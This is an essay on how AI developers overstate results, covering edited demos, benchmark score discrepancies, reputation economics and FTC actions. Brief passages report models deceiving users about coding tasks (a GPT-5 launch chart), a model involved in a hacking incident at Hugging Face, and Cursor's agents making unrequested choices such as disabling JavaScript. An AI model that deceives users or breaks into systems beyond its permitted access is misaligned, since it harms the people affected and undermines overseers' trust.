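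On 6 December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which a person draws, gestures and shuffles cups while a voice comments on what is happening. As the person draws a duck, Gemini seems to follow each new line and to answer spoken questions at once. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, the video had 1.6 million views, but Gemini had responded to still images from the footage and questions typed by Google's staff, not to voice or video.

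Google had published many of the real prompts on the same day in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a blog post by one of its creative directors. In the video, Gemini recognises a game of rock, paper, scissors from a few hand movements. In the blog post, Gemini received three photographs together, with the typed words "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." Given only the photograph of the fist, it had described a person knocking on a wooden door. For the game with the cups and ball, the prompt first gave Gemini a way to record the ball's position and worked through two swaps as examples.

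Google's Gemini video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout", according to *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*, by the law firm Kelley Drye. In a further note, Google said it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but viewers had to click "more" under the video to read it. Five days after the launch, Google vice president Sissie Hsiao told a conference that the video was "completely real" because all the prompts and responses were real (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*).

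Hsiao's defence is fair about Gemini's answers, and cutting pauses is ordinary editing. But the notes mentioned only length and speed, whereas viewers were impressed because Gemini seemed to watch and listen. The missing hint also matters because the person who typed it had done part of the reasoning. Google removed the video from YouTube's search results in September 2024 after an advertising inquiry, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024). By the end of that year, Google and OpenAI had released assistants that could discuss live video, so the demonstration was about a year ahead of the product.

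### Choosing the best attempt: OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI's best-known robotics video, from October 2019, shows a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube in real time, without cuts. The accompanying post, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), gave the hand's success rate as 60 percent when the cube needed 15 face rotations and 20 percent on the hardest scrambles, which need 26.

Those rates come from only ten trials, according to *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), so the hand managed the longer sequence twice. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. The hand also started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which the researchers considered as difficult as solving it.

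Viewers can learn even less about the success rate from a film of one success. If a system succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a 20 percent success rate, ten attempts give an 89 percent chance of a success to film. At a 5 percent rate, 50 attempts give a 92 percent chance. OpenAI's post gave the success rates but not the number of takes.

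*An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, JPT's excerpt from an essay by Marcus, describes an interview with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that *The Economist* published in 2019. The magazine called the answers "unedited", but its journalist had chosen each one from five. If half of a model's answers are coherent, a set of five will include at least one coherent answer about 97 percent of the time.

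Marcus's main complaint about the robot was the word "solve". The neural networks had learned to handle the cube, but a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, chose which faces to turn. *Cube Controversy* reports that the cube also contained sensors that tracked its parts. *The Washington Post* corrected its story to explain that the research was about handling the cube. OpenAI had mentioned the algorithm in its post, so a careful reader could have avoided the mistake.

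### Hidden human help: Devin and Cursor's browser

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced a $21 million funding round and introduced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*, Cognition said Devin had "completed real jobs on Upwork", a website where clients hire freelancers. A video seemed to show Devin doing one of these jobs.

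Carl Brown, a software developer, compared the video with the client's request and published a rebuttal. A summary on the programmers' forum Hacker News lists his main points. The client had asked for instructions for setting up existing software, but Devin wrote code. Devin appeared to fix errors in the client's chosen software, but the files it fixed were not part of that software, so it had probably created them itself. The software also came with its own instructions.

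The human help here was in setting the task. Someone picked this job from thousands and gave Devin a different assignment from the one the client wanted, which let the result look like a finished job. ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations* reported that outside researchers could not reproduce the advertised results. Devin completed three of the 20 tasks that researchers at the lab Answer.AI gave it.

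Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, announced a more ambitious project on 14 January 2026. It said that hundreds of AI agents had worked on a web browser for close to a week and written more than a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote in a post that the browser "kind of works", and the post had more than 6 million views, according to Goldman (2026), *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. Truell also wrote that the browser had three million lines of code and a "from-scratch" engine for displaying pages, according to Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, a digest of an article in The Register.

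Cursor had published the code, so other people tried to run it. Two days later a developer reported that the code failed with 34 errors, that none of the last 100 saved versions worked either, and that Cursor had provided no instructions for building it (embedding-shapes (2026), *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). The developer suspected that the browser had never worked.

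That suspicion went too far. Wilson Lin, the Cursor engineer in charge of the project, later told Simon Willison that the agents saved thousands of changes an hour at their peak, so 100 versions could be a few minutes' work (Willison 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). He had let the agents make small errors because requiring every version to run would have slowed them down.

Lin soon published a repaired version. On 19 January Willison followed the new instructions and got a working browser (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison, 2026). It displayed Google's home page and his own site legibly, with a few glitches such as a huge plus sign near a button. This supports the claim that the browser "kind of works", although Willison tested a newer version than the one Cursor had announced.

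The words "from scratch" were harder to defend. The agents had used other people's code for some page layouts, and a commenter on Hacker News found that they had also used parts of Servo, an existing browser engine, though the commenter said much of the rest was original. Lin told Willison that he had never specified how much the agents should write themselves. The agents had also switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because their own system for running it was unfinished. R&D World counted 3.16 million lines, close to Truell's three million, but only by including outside code, test files and generated documentation.

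The project's main selling point was that the agents worked without people. Lin said that nobody could steer a run once it had started and that he could only stop it. This is his own account, but it fits the agents' odd choices, which a supervisor would probably have prevented. Cursor could have avoided much of the criticism by trying to build the browser from a fresh copy of the public code, which would have taken minutes.

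### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI made comparable mistakes at the live launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In a chart of coding test scores, the bar for GPT-5 without extended reasoning (52.8 percent) was taller than the bar for the older o3 model (69.1 percent). The o3 bar was the same height as the bar for GPT-4o (30.8 percent).

Another chart showed how often models deceived users about coding tasks. It gave GPT-5's rate as 50 percent, but the correct figure was 16.5 percent. Altman called the charts a "mega chart screwup". The first chart made GPT-5 look better than it was and the second made it look worse, which suggests haste rather than a plan to deceive.

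During the same broadcast, GPT-5 gave a common but incorrect textbook explanation of how wings produce lift. In this explanation, air passing over the curved top of a wing has further to travel, so it must move faster to rejoin the air passing underneath. In fact, nothing makes the two streams meet again, and the air above reaches the back of the wing first. A wing produces lift by pushing air downwards, with lower pressure above the wing than below it.

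Nobody at OpenAI caught these errors before the broadcast, although comparing the charts with their labels once would have revealed the first two. Google made a similar mistake in its 2023 advertisement for Bard.

### Why two testers get different scores

A self-reported score can be accurate and still differ from the one an outsider gets. The developer may give the model more computing time, use a different set of questions, or test a version that the public never receives.

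All of these may have affected o3's score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25 percent of the problems, when no other model had passed 2 percent. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10 percent. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and noted that its test had 290 problems while an earlier set had 180. The released o3 was also a different version, adjusted for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December chart had included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's, but most of the publicity was about the higher one.

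Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, object more strongly to how the test was set up. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, and neither company disclosed this until o3 was announced. The companies had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Branford and Kraft argue that such conduct "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".

Critics are right that outsiders could not verify a verbal promise and should have been told who had paid. But a conflict of interest does not prove cheating, and a model that had memorised the answers would be unlikely to have scored only 10 percent in Epoch AI's test.

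When Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025, it advertised second place on the Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta disclosed only in small print that an "experimental" version tuned for conversation had earned this ranking. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the Arena added it. The Arena's operators said that Meta had misread their rules, and they changed them.

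Meta had also tested 27 private versions on the Arena before the launch, according to a study led by researchers at the AI company Cohere. If 27 equally good models each receive a rating with some random error, the highest rating will on average be about two standard errors too high, or about 20 points if the standard error is 10.

Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He had left the company by then, but his account fits what the Arena found.

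Since then, developers have discussed test settings more openly, and they sometimes complain that outsiders' scores are too low. The non-profit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that come without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with ARC Prize's official software. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI reported 38.3 percent with two settings it already used in ChatGPT. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the other condensed long conversations.

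François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted part of this argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out software designed for the test but considered general settings fair if any paying developer could use them.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both the standard software and OpenAI's settings, on games it does not publish in full. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's settings. The standard score varied from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With OpenAI's settings, the score stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 percent, so picking the best run made little difference.

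OpenAI led its announcement with the higher score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised this. (A harness is the software that connects a model to a test.) The title goes too far, because OpenAI's settings preserved the model's own reasoning and did not supply solutions. The higher score measures what the model can do with tools its maker provides, while the lower one allows comparison with other companies' models under the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both, clearly labelled. It called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

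In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also reported that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI uses a computer, against 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The mathematics described earlier makes the argument over whether o3 deserved 10 or 25 percent look small, but the reasons for that discrepancy still apply to new self-reported scores like these.

### What outside testers find now

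The Remote Labor Index tests the kind of claim that Cognition made for Devin. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including design, software and video animation. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* gives their total value as more than $140,000. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's work, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's version is at least as good.

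| Date | Best agent | Score | Projects out of 240 | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | The index's creators |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | The index's creators |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | About 99 | Anthropic |

The first score appears on Scale AI's project page, and the second in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 percent for Fable 5, a trivial difference. Anthropic published the latest score on 9 November in its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which gives about 21 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

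Sampling error cannot explain the increase, because a score of 41.3 percent on 240 projects has a margin of error of about six percentage points. But the creators gave the July models stronger supporting software than earlier ones, which may account for part of the increase.

The November score is also the developer's own, and scores on a test that relies on human judgement depend on who the judges are. Results from the index's creators confirm the rapid rise up to July, but they cover an earlier model. Epoch AI takes its scores for the index from the creators' leaderboards, so they are not separate confirmation.

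Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on many developers' models, provides a better check on launch claims. In November 2026, its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* ranked Google's model third overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. This ranking supports the three companies' general claim that their models are among the best available. Artificial Analysis also found that Neon matched Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task.

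Even an independent ranking can depend on how testers count refusals. Claude Fable 5 refuses some questions because of Anthropic's safety policies, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer in its place. Artificial Analysis included those substitute answers in June 2026 and ranked Fable 5 first, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Its rank dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures. Customers whose questions rarely trigger a refusal would care more about the first ranking, while a biologist might care more about the second.

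Another problem is that a test may not measure what its name suggests. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 tests of language models, which found that more than half either did not define the ability they were supposed to measure or relied on a disputed definition. They go too far in concluding that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and make AI seem too complicated for outsiders to judge. Scores on mathematics tests, for example, rose before AI systems began to prove major new theorems. But a test can still differ greatly from the work it represents.

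In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two have similar scores on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

This result is compatible with Anthropic's 41.3 percent, because matching one freelancer's finished project is a different standard from matching an employee who knows what the organisation needs. Epoch AI's tasks also come from a single research group, whose staff may be especially strict about work they do themselves. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify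 the most important findings.

Epoch AI also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A developer that uses its own model as a grader could therefore unintentionally overstate its launch scores. Human graders who don't know which work came from the AI would be a sensible safeguard.

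## Does a wrong claim cost a developer its reputation?

An inflated score or a misleading video hurts a developer only if people then trust the developer less. In the simple model of checking, that damage is L, the loss from exposure. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what causes such a loss and when the fear of it keeps a seller honest.

### When honesty pays

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market with no courts to enforce promises, where managers care only about money and buyers cannot judge a product until they have paid for it. A firm can make a large profit once by selling poor goods at the price of good ones, but its customers then tell everyone else, and nobody trusts it again. A firm that keeps its promises makes a smaller profit every period.

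Let H be the profit that a trusted firm makes in each period, D the profit that a firm makes in the one period when it deceives its customers, and r the interest rate per period. The honest firm's profits are worth H/(1 + r) + H/(1 + r)² + … today, which adds up to H/r. The deceiver's single profit is worth D/(1 + r). Honesty therefore pays when H/r is greater than D/(1 + r), which rearranges to:

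D/H < (1 + r)/r

At an interest rate of 5 percent, deception pays only if it earns a firm more than 21 times its usual profit. This deters cheating only if the usual profit is above zero. Perfect competition pushes prices down to cost, so a firm earns nothing from its customers' trust and loses nothing by betraying it. Klein and Leffler concluded that firms will cheat at such prices even if every buyer hears about it.

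By this reasoning the leading AI developers have a lot to lose, because investors value them largely for profits they expect later. But a company that may run out of money, or that thinks the first to reach some milestone will take most of the market, cares less about later profits, which has the same effect as a higher r. If r is 100 percent, deception is more profitable than honesty once it brings in more than twice the usual profit.

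Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, argued that customers have to pay more than cost for high quality, or the seller will profit more by cutting quality before they notice. The 1980 working version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, shows how much this premium depends on how well buyers detect poor quality. Suppose a careful product costs 100 to make, a careless one costs 60, and the interest rate is 10 percent per period. If buyers notice the difference after one period, a price of 104 is enough to keep the seller honest. If they take ten periods to notice, the price has to be about 164. If they notice after one period but only one time in ten, it has to be 140.

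These models describe the sale of goods rather than announcements, but a developer that skips a check saves money in much the same way. They also leave out conscience. Many researchers who sign a claim would want it to be accurate even if nobody could find out it was wrong. Researchers also have reputations of their own.

For reputation to restrain an AI developer that doesn't have such scruples, four things have to happen after a wrong claim:

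- Outsiders find the error.
- They connect it with the developer.
- Buyers remember it when they next choose a product.
- Buyers have a better alternative.

If one of these four things rarely happens, the others can have little effect. If each happened half the time, independently, only one wrong claim in sixteen would lose the developer any customers.

### Two chatbot launches in one week

The best-known case of a costly error is Google's launch of Bard, its rival to ChatGPT. On 6 February 2023 Google posted a video on Twitter in which a user asked Bard which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to share with a nine-year-old. One of Bard's answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken the first such picture in 2004.

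Reuters reported Bard's mistake on Wednesday, just before Google presented its AI plans at a live event. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 9 percent that day and closed more than 7 percent down, according to CNBC's *Alphabet shares fall 7% following Google's A.I. event* (2023). RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong* puts the day's loss in market value at $100 billion. KSL's *How much money did Google lose after new Bard AI chatbot error?* reports that the shares fell just over 4 percent more on Thursday, bringing the loss to $160 billion, but says only that the error "likely played a role".

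Investors had other reasons to sell. Google's event did not explain how or when Bard would become part of its search engine. Microsoft had shown a version of Bing with ChatGPT's technology the day before, and had already released it. Alphabet had also just had a disappointing quarter, though investors knew that before Wednesday. An event study cannot separate the effect of the error from that of the event, because investors learned of both on the same day. The shares also kept falling on Thursday, when the error was no longer news, which suggests that much of the worry was about competition. Investors who reacted to the error may have taken it as a sign that Google was behind rather than dishonest.

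Microsoft's demonstration contained errors too. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, reports that Bing summarised the clothing company Gap's latest results and gave its adjusted operating margin as 5.9 percent instead of 3.9 percent. Bing also said that Gap expected sales to grow by more than 10 percent, but Gap expected them to fall. The correct figures were in a public document, but six days passed before Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, published the mistakes, adding that "no one noticed" them at the time. Brereton had not set out to find errors, according to *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo*.

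Gordon mentions no fall in Microsoft's shares, although Bing's errors were arguably worse, since someone might invest based on them. One reason may be that Microsoft had less search business to lose. Mezha.Media put Bing's share of the search market at about 3 percent, while Google's search business was enormous. This fits Klein and Leffler's reasoning, but it also means the penalty depended more on the company's position than on the size of its mistake.

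The loss probably did not make Google more careful. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI failures, lists a "trusted tester" programme as Google's longer-term change after the Bard error. But Google had said two days before Reuters found the mistake that selected testers were already using Bard. Ten months after the error, the company published the edited Gemini video.

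Both companies had made the mistakes in their own demonstrations, so it was clear whom to blame. Klein and Leffler note that when buyers cannot tell sellers apart, one firm's poor quality reduces sales for all of them. Similarly, readers who learn of several inflated claims might conclude that all AI companies exaggerate. A careful developer would then lose credibility because of its rivals' mistakes and gain little from its own accuracy.

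### What customers do when they find out

In *AI-washing* (2025), the marketing researchers Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla tested how people react to false statements about AI. The term usually means overstating what a product's AI does or falsely claiming that it uses AI, but their study also included a company that hides its use of AI.

Researchers asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictitious company that said it either did or did not use AI. In the scenario, the customer falls ill some months later, gets less money than expected, and learns whether AI calculated the payment. Participants then rated the company and their likelihood of renewing on scales from 1 to 7.

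| The insurer's claim | What it did | Attitude to the insurer | Likelihood of renewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses AI | Used AI | 2.49 | 2.04 |
| It uses AI | Did not use AI | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| It does not use AI | Used AI | 2.12 | 1.95 |
| It does not use AI | Did not use AI | 3.39 | 3.06 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla found that an insurer that falsely claimed to use AI did about as well as one that claimed it truthfully, but an insurer that falsely denied using AI did much worse than one that denied it truthfully. They suggest that people have come to expect companies to boast about AI, and suspect a company that hides it.

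Once customers knew the truth, an insurer without AI was better off having admitted it. The honest insurer scored 3.39 for attitude and the one that had falsely claimed to use AI scored 2.44, a gap too large to be chance with 100 people in each group. Some of the gap may reflect dislike of AI in insurance, because participants also gave low ratings to the insurer that used AI openly.

Every participant in the experiment was told the truth, which real customers often never learn. The claims in it were about whether a company used AI, and people may react differently to a developer that overstates how good its model is. The gain from boasting could still exceed the loss. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla cite an estimate that start-ups that mention AI attract 15 to 50 percent more investment than those that don't.

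Customers of AI developers have alternatives. In November 2026 the three models that Artificial Analysis ranked highest came from three different companies. A person can try another chatbot in minutes, though a business that has built its software around one model would find it harder to switch. Switching makes sense only if the rival is more trustworthy or has a better product. If competition led to a price war that wiped out profits, it would also remove the reward for being trusted.

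Most customers probably judge a model by using it rather than by its launch post. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that even when buyers judge a product imperfectly, better firms end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and more arrive through word of mouth. So a developer that has earned a reputation for good products can have a poor one for accurate announcements without much harm. A programmer who likes Cursor's coding tool has little reason to abandon it over a claim about a web browser that the company never sold.

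### Did embarrassment change OpenAI?

The Erdős post of October 2025 embarrassed OpenAI in front of the mathematicians it most needed to impress, so the following year is a reasonable test of whether embarrassment makes a developer more careful. If it does, we would expect OpenAI to have checked more carefully whether its results were new, and to have asked specialists before announcing them.

OpenAI was more careful at first after the mathematician Thomas Bloom corrected its claim about ten Erdős problems in October 2025. Its November paper described the ten solutions correctly, and in May 2026 it showed its disproof of the unit distance conjecture to nine mathematicians, including Bloom, before announcing it. But in August it again overstated how new its results were, then changed the wording without saying so. In October 2026 it reported how many problems it had attempted and kept a public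 record of corrections, which were both improvements, but it published most of the manuscripts before any outsider had read them.

Explanations other than embarrassment also fit much of this record. OpenAI's models became able to write formal proofs of major results, which made correctness easier to ensure. Most people would not have believed the disproof of a famous conjecture until specialists vouched for it, so the specialists' comments also helped the publicity. By the summer OpenAI had filed for a stock-market listing, and its lawyers may have wanted more careful wording. Mathematicians had also become better organised, and the advisory group in Princeton gave the company someone to consult.

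The conduct of other developers doesn't settle the question. Google DeepMind, which hadn't made a mistake like OpenAI's, published its failures on Erdős problems in December 2025. It may have learned from OpenAI's mistake, or it may have planned to publish them anyway. Anthropic had the same chance to learn, but in September 2026 it said that nobody had noticed the repeats in its enzyme system, when at least one specialist had.

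Embarrassment over October probably explains some of the care OpenAI took in May, including its decision to invite Bloom. The effect of that embarrassment is harder to see in August, when the company made a similar mistake.

### The summer of hype

In September 2026, Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, who directs a computational linguistics laboratory at the University of Washington, sharply criticised AI publicity in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*. The article reviews the year's events since April. Anthropic said its Mythos model was better than most security experts at finding software flaws. OpenAI was involved in a hacking incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents with their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced breakthroughs in mathematics. According to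 Gebru and Bender, the press covered all of this breathlessly and often repeated the companies' own language, which made the software sound like an early form of AGI. Specialists who looked more closely found that poor security explained the hacking and that the mathematics was less new than it seemed.

Their essay is about hype in general, but it points to two weaknesses in the theory of reputation. The first is that admitting a failure can advertise the model. Gebru and Bender remark that Anthropic disclosed its incidents proudly and Meta reluctantly. If people hear that a model broke into another company's systems and conclude that it must be very powerful, the developer may gain from the admission. In the simple model of checking, L would then be negative. This can happen only with failures that suggest power, unlike Bard's mistake about the telescope or the sign error in OpenAI's October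 manuscripts.

The other weakness is that reputation works as a check only if people hold the company responsible for what it built and how it tested it. Gebru and Bender argue that a phrase like "rogue model" shifts responsibility from the company to its product.

They are less convincing about mathematics. The August complaints about credit were justified, but the theorems are proved, and they settled questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. A result isn't a marketing exercise just because its proof uses older ideas.

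By the time someone has checked a claim about one model, the developer is often selling the next, so the correction seems to be about an obsolete product. When Google removed its Gemini video from YouTube's search results, for example, it was only a few months from having a product that could do most of what the video had shown. Customers who want to know about the current model then have a sensible reason to ignore the old error. But the error is still relevant to how far they should trust the next announcement, because the same company, and often the same people, will write it.

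Frequent releases do not by themselves weaken reputation in Shapiro's model. The premium depends on how long detection takes in calendar time, so ten launches in that time are no worse than one. More frequent purchases help, because they give customers more chances to punish a seller. Frequent launches would weaken reputation if each one made people forget the last. Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers never forget, and noted that forgetting would increase the gain from cheating. No one appears to have measured how quickly customers forget an AI company's mistakes, so the size of this effect is a guess.

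In *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that hype does harm whether or not it describes AI correctly, because it concentrates money and power in the AI industry and leaves the public with little say. He thinks accuracy is the wrong thing to worry about, and he calls for organised opposition instead of the usual advice to teach people more about the technology. If he is right, his main complaint would remain even if every wrong claim damaged a developer's reputation, since a company can become very powerful by making accurate claims. But people who use a claim to choose a medicine or a research topic still need it to be accurate.

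The best reply to the critics is that many errors come to light quickly. Outsiders exposed Sakana's faulty code in a day and challenged Anthropic's claim to have found something new in four days. Rivals help expose errors, as Demis Hassabis did after the Erdős post, but they have less reason to mention faults they share, such as leaving out the number of failed attempts.

Credibility can also recover for good reasons. Seven months after criticising the Erdős post, Bloom helped to verify OpenAI's disproof and then built on it. In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm that cheats never wins its customers back, but mathematicians could judge OpenAI's next claim without trusting the company because they could read the proof. Trust matters more when outsiders can't check a claim, such as a company's account of how much its staff helped the model. Bloom's endorsement of a theorem gives little reason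 to believe such an account.

### Are the outside experts independent?

The reply to the critics depends on experts being free to say what they think. Some of the people best placed to judge AI developers work for them, receive money from them or depend on them for access. Mark Sellke, an academic on leave, was working at OpenAI when he searched for the Erdős solutions. The nine mathematicians could comment on the unit distance proof in May because OpenAI had shown it to them. Epoch AI accepted OpenAI's money to build FrontierMath, and OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on mathematics produced by AI.

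Such ties do not always stop people from speaking up. Epoch AI published a score for o3 that was less than half the figure OpenAI had publicised. The nine mathematicians praised the unit distance proof but also traced its ingredients to earlier work. Andrew Kahng asked *Nature* to retract his admiring commentary on Google's chip-design paper after he tested the method.

A developer has more power over critics it employs than over those who receive its grants or invitations. Google dismissed Satrajit Chatterjee after he challenged its chip-design work. He and Google dispute the reason, but other employees could see that he had lost his job. Pressure on outsiders is harder to detect, because a professor who softens a comment to keep early access to a model has little reason to admit it.

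A company can also get a favourable set of opinions without pressuring anyone. If it shows a result to ten specialists and three are enthusiastic, it can publish only those three comments, all of them sincere. Readers would need to know how many people it asked. The Human Mathematics Association's call for mathematicians to stop cooperating with OpenAI could make this worse. If the sceptics refuse to take part and the enthusiasts continue, the company will hear only from enthusiasts, even if it doesn't try to select them.

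If a consultant paid by the developer finds that a proof is valid, other people can check the proof themselves, so the payment does little harm. An opinion that a result is important, or that a model worked mostly on its own, is much harder to check. For such opinions, readers need to know who paid the expert, what access the company provided, and whether the company could have stopped the expert from publishing an unfavourable view.

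## Can the law hold a developer to an inaccurate claim?

Regulators and courts can make a developer pay for a wrong claim even after customers have forgotten it. Most of the relevant law protects buyers of products or shares, so a claim is easiest to punish when someone paid money because of it. Many AI announcements do not ask anyone to pay for anything, which makes inaccurate claims in them harder to punish.

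### What makes a claim deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency in the United States, enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its policy statement (FTC, 1983), a claim or the omission of a fact is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably. If the company is addressing specialists, the FTC considers whether a reasonable specialist is likely to be misled. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's choices about the product. The agency doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone.

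Materiality is often easy to establish because the FTC presumes that explicit claims are material. A company is unlikely to advertise something it thinks customers do not care about.

The law allows puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary people do not take seriously, so a developer could probably call its chatbot "amazing" without any evidence. But the FTC rejected this defence for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made the seller's other exaggerations more believable. Small print may not make up for a false headline either, since a reasonable person may read only the headline. The note that viewers of Google's Gemini video could read only by clicking "more" would therefore have been a weak defence.

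The law also requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it (FTC, 1984). How much evidence it needs depends partly on the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. A company that advertises that "tests prove" something must have those tests. Finding proof later does not excuse the company, although the FTC will often drop the matter if the claim turns out to be true.

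This rule penalises a company for failing to check, even if it was right. In the simple model of checking, let F be the penalty for having no evidence and s the chance that the regulator asks for it. Checking before the announcement then pays when:

p(qL − (G − g)) + sF > c

With the earlier illustrative numbers, and an accurate version worth 10 units less than the exaggerated one, checking first was worthwhile only if q was above 0.6. With the rule, if F is 20 and s is 5 percent, that threshold falls to 0.4. The rule is especially useful with an overconfident developer. If the developer puts the chance of error at 0.05 instead of 0.1, it never checks without the rule, but with the rule it checks if q is above 0.6.

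### What the FTC has done about AI claims

Orrick's *FTC Targets Unfair or Deceptive AI Practices With Five New Enforcement Actions* (2024) describes five cases that the FTC announced in September 2024 as Operation AI Comply. Three were against businesses that promised customers large incomes from online shops, supposedly with the help of AI. According to Werner's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (2024), the FTC later obtained permanent bans against the operators of two of these businesses, Ascend Ecom and Ecommerce Empire Builders. These schemes would have been illegal even without any mention of AI.

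The case closest to an AI developer's announcement concerned DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the product's limits.

The fifth company, Rytr, sold a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, after a change of administration, saying the order unduly burdened AI innovation. However, the lawyer Michael Meuti noted a year after the operation began that the agency was still bringing cases about false AI claims.

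The FTC's case against Workado concerned the company's claim that its tool for detecting AI-written text was more than 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, but customers mostly submitted marketing text. On non-academic text written by AI, it was right about 53 percent of the time.

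The final order bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of such tools without reliable evidence. Workado must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance for several years. The company did not have to pay anything, which is common because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to recover customers' money. A company that breaks an order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation.

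The penalty for a first offence is therefore small, which makes F small in the model. An established company would still have reason to avoid a 20-year order. What evidence would satisfy the FTC is also unclear. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for AI performance claims were still developing and would probably involve information about a model's testing and training.

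In October 2026 the FTC turned to the largest developers, sending legal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which relied on Axios's anonymous source, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the agency asked mainly about security incidents and safeguards but also requested marketing materials. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

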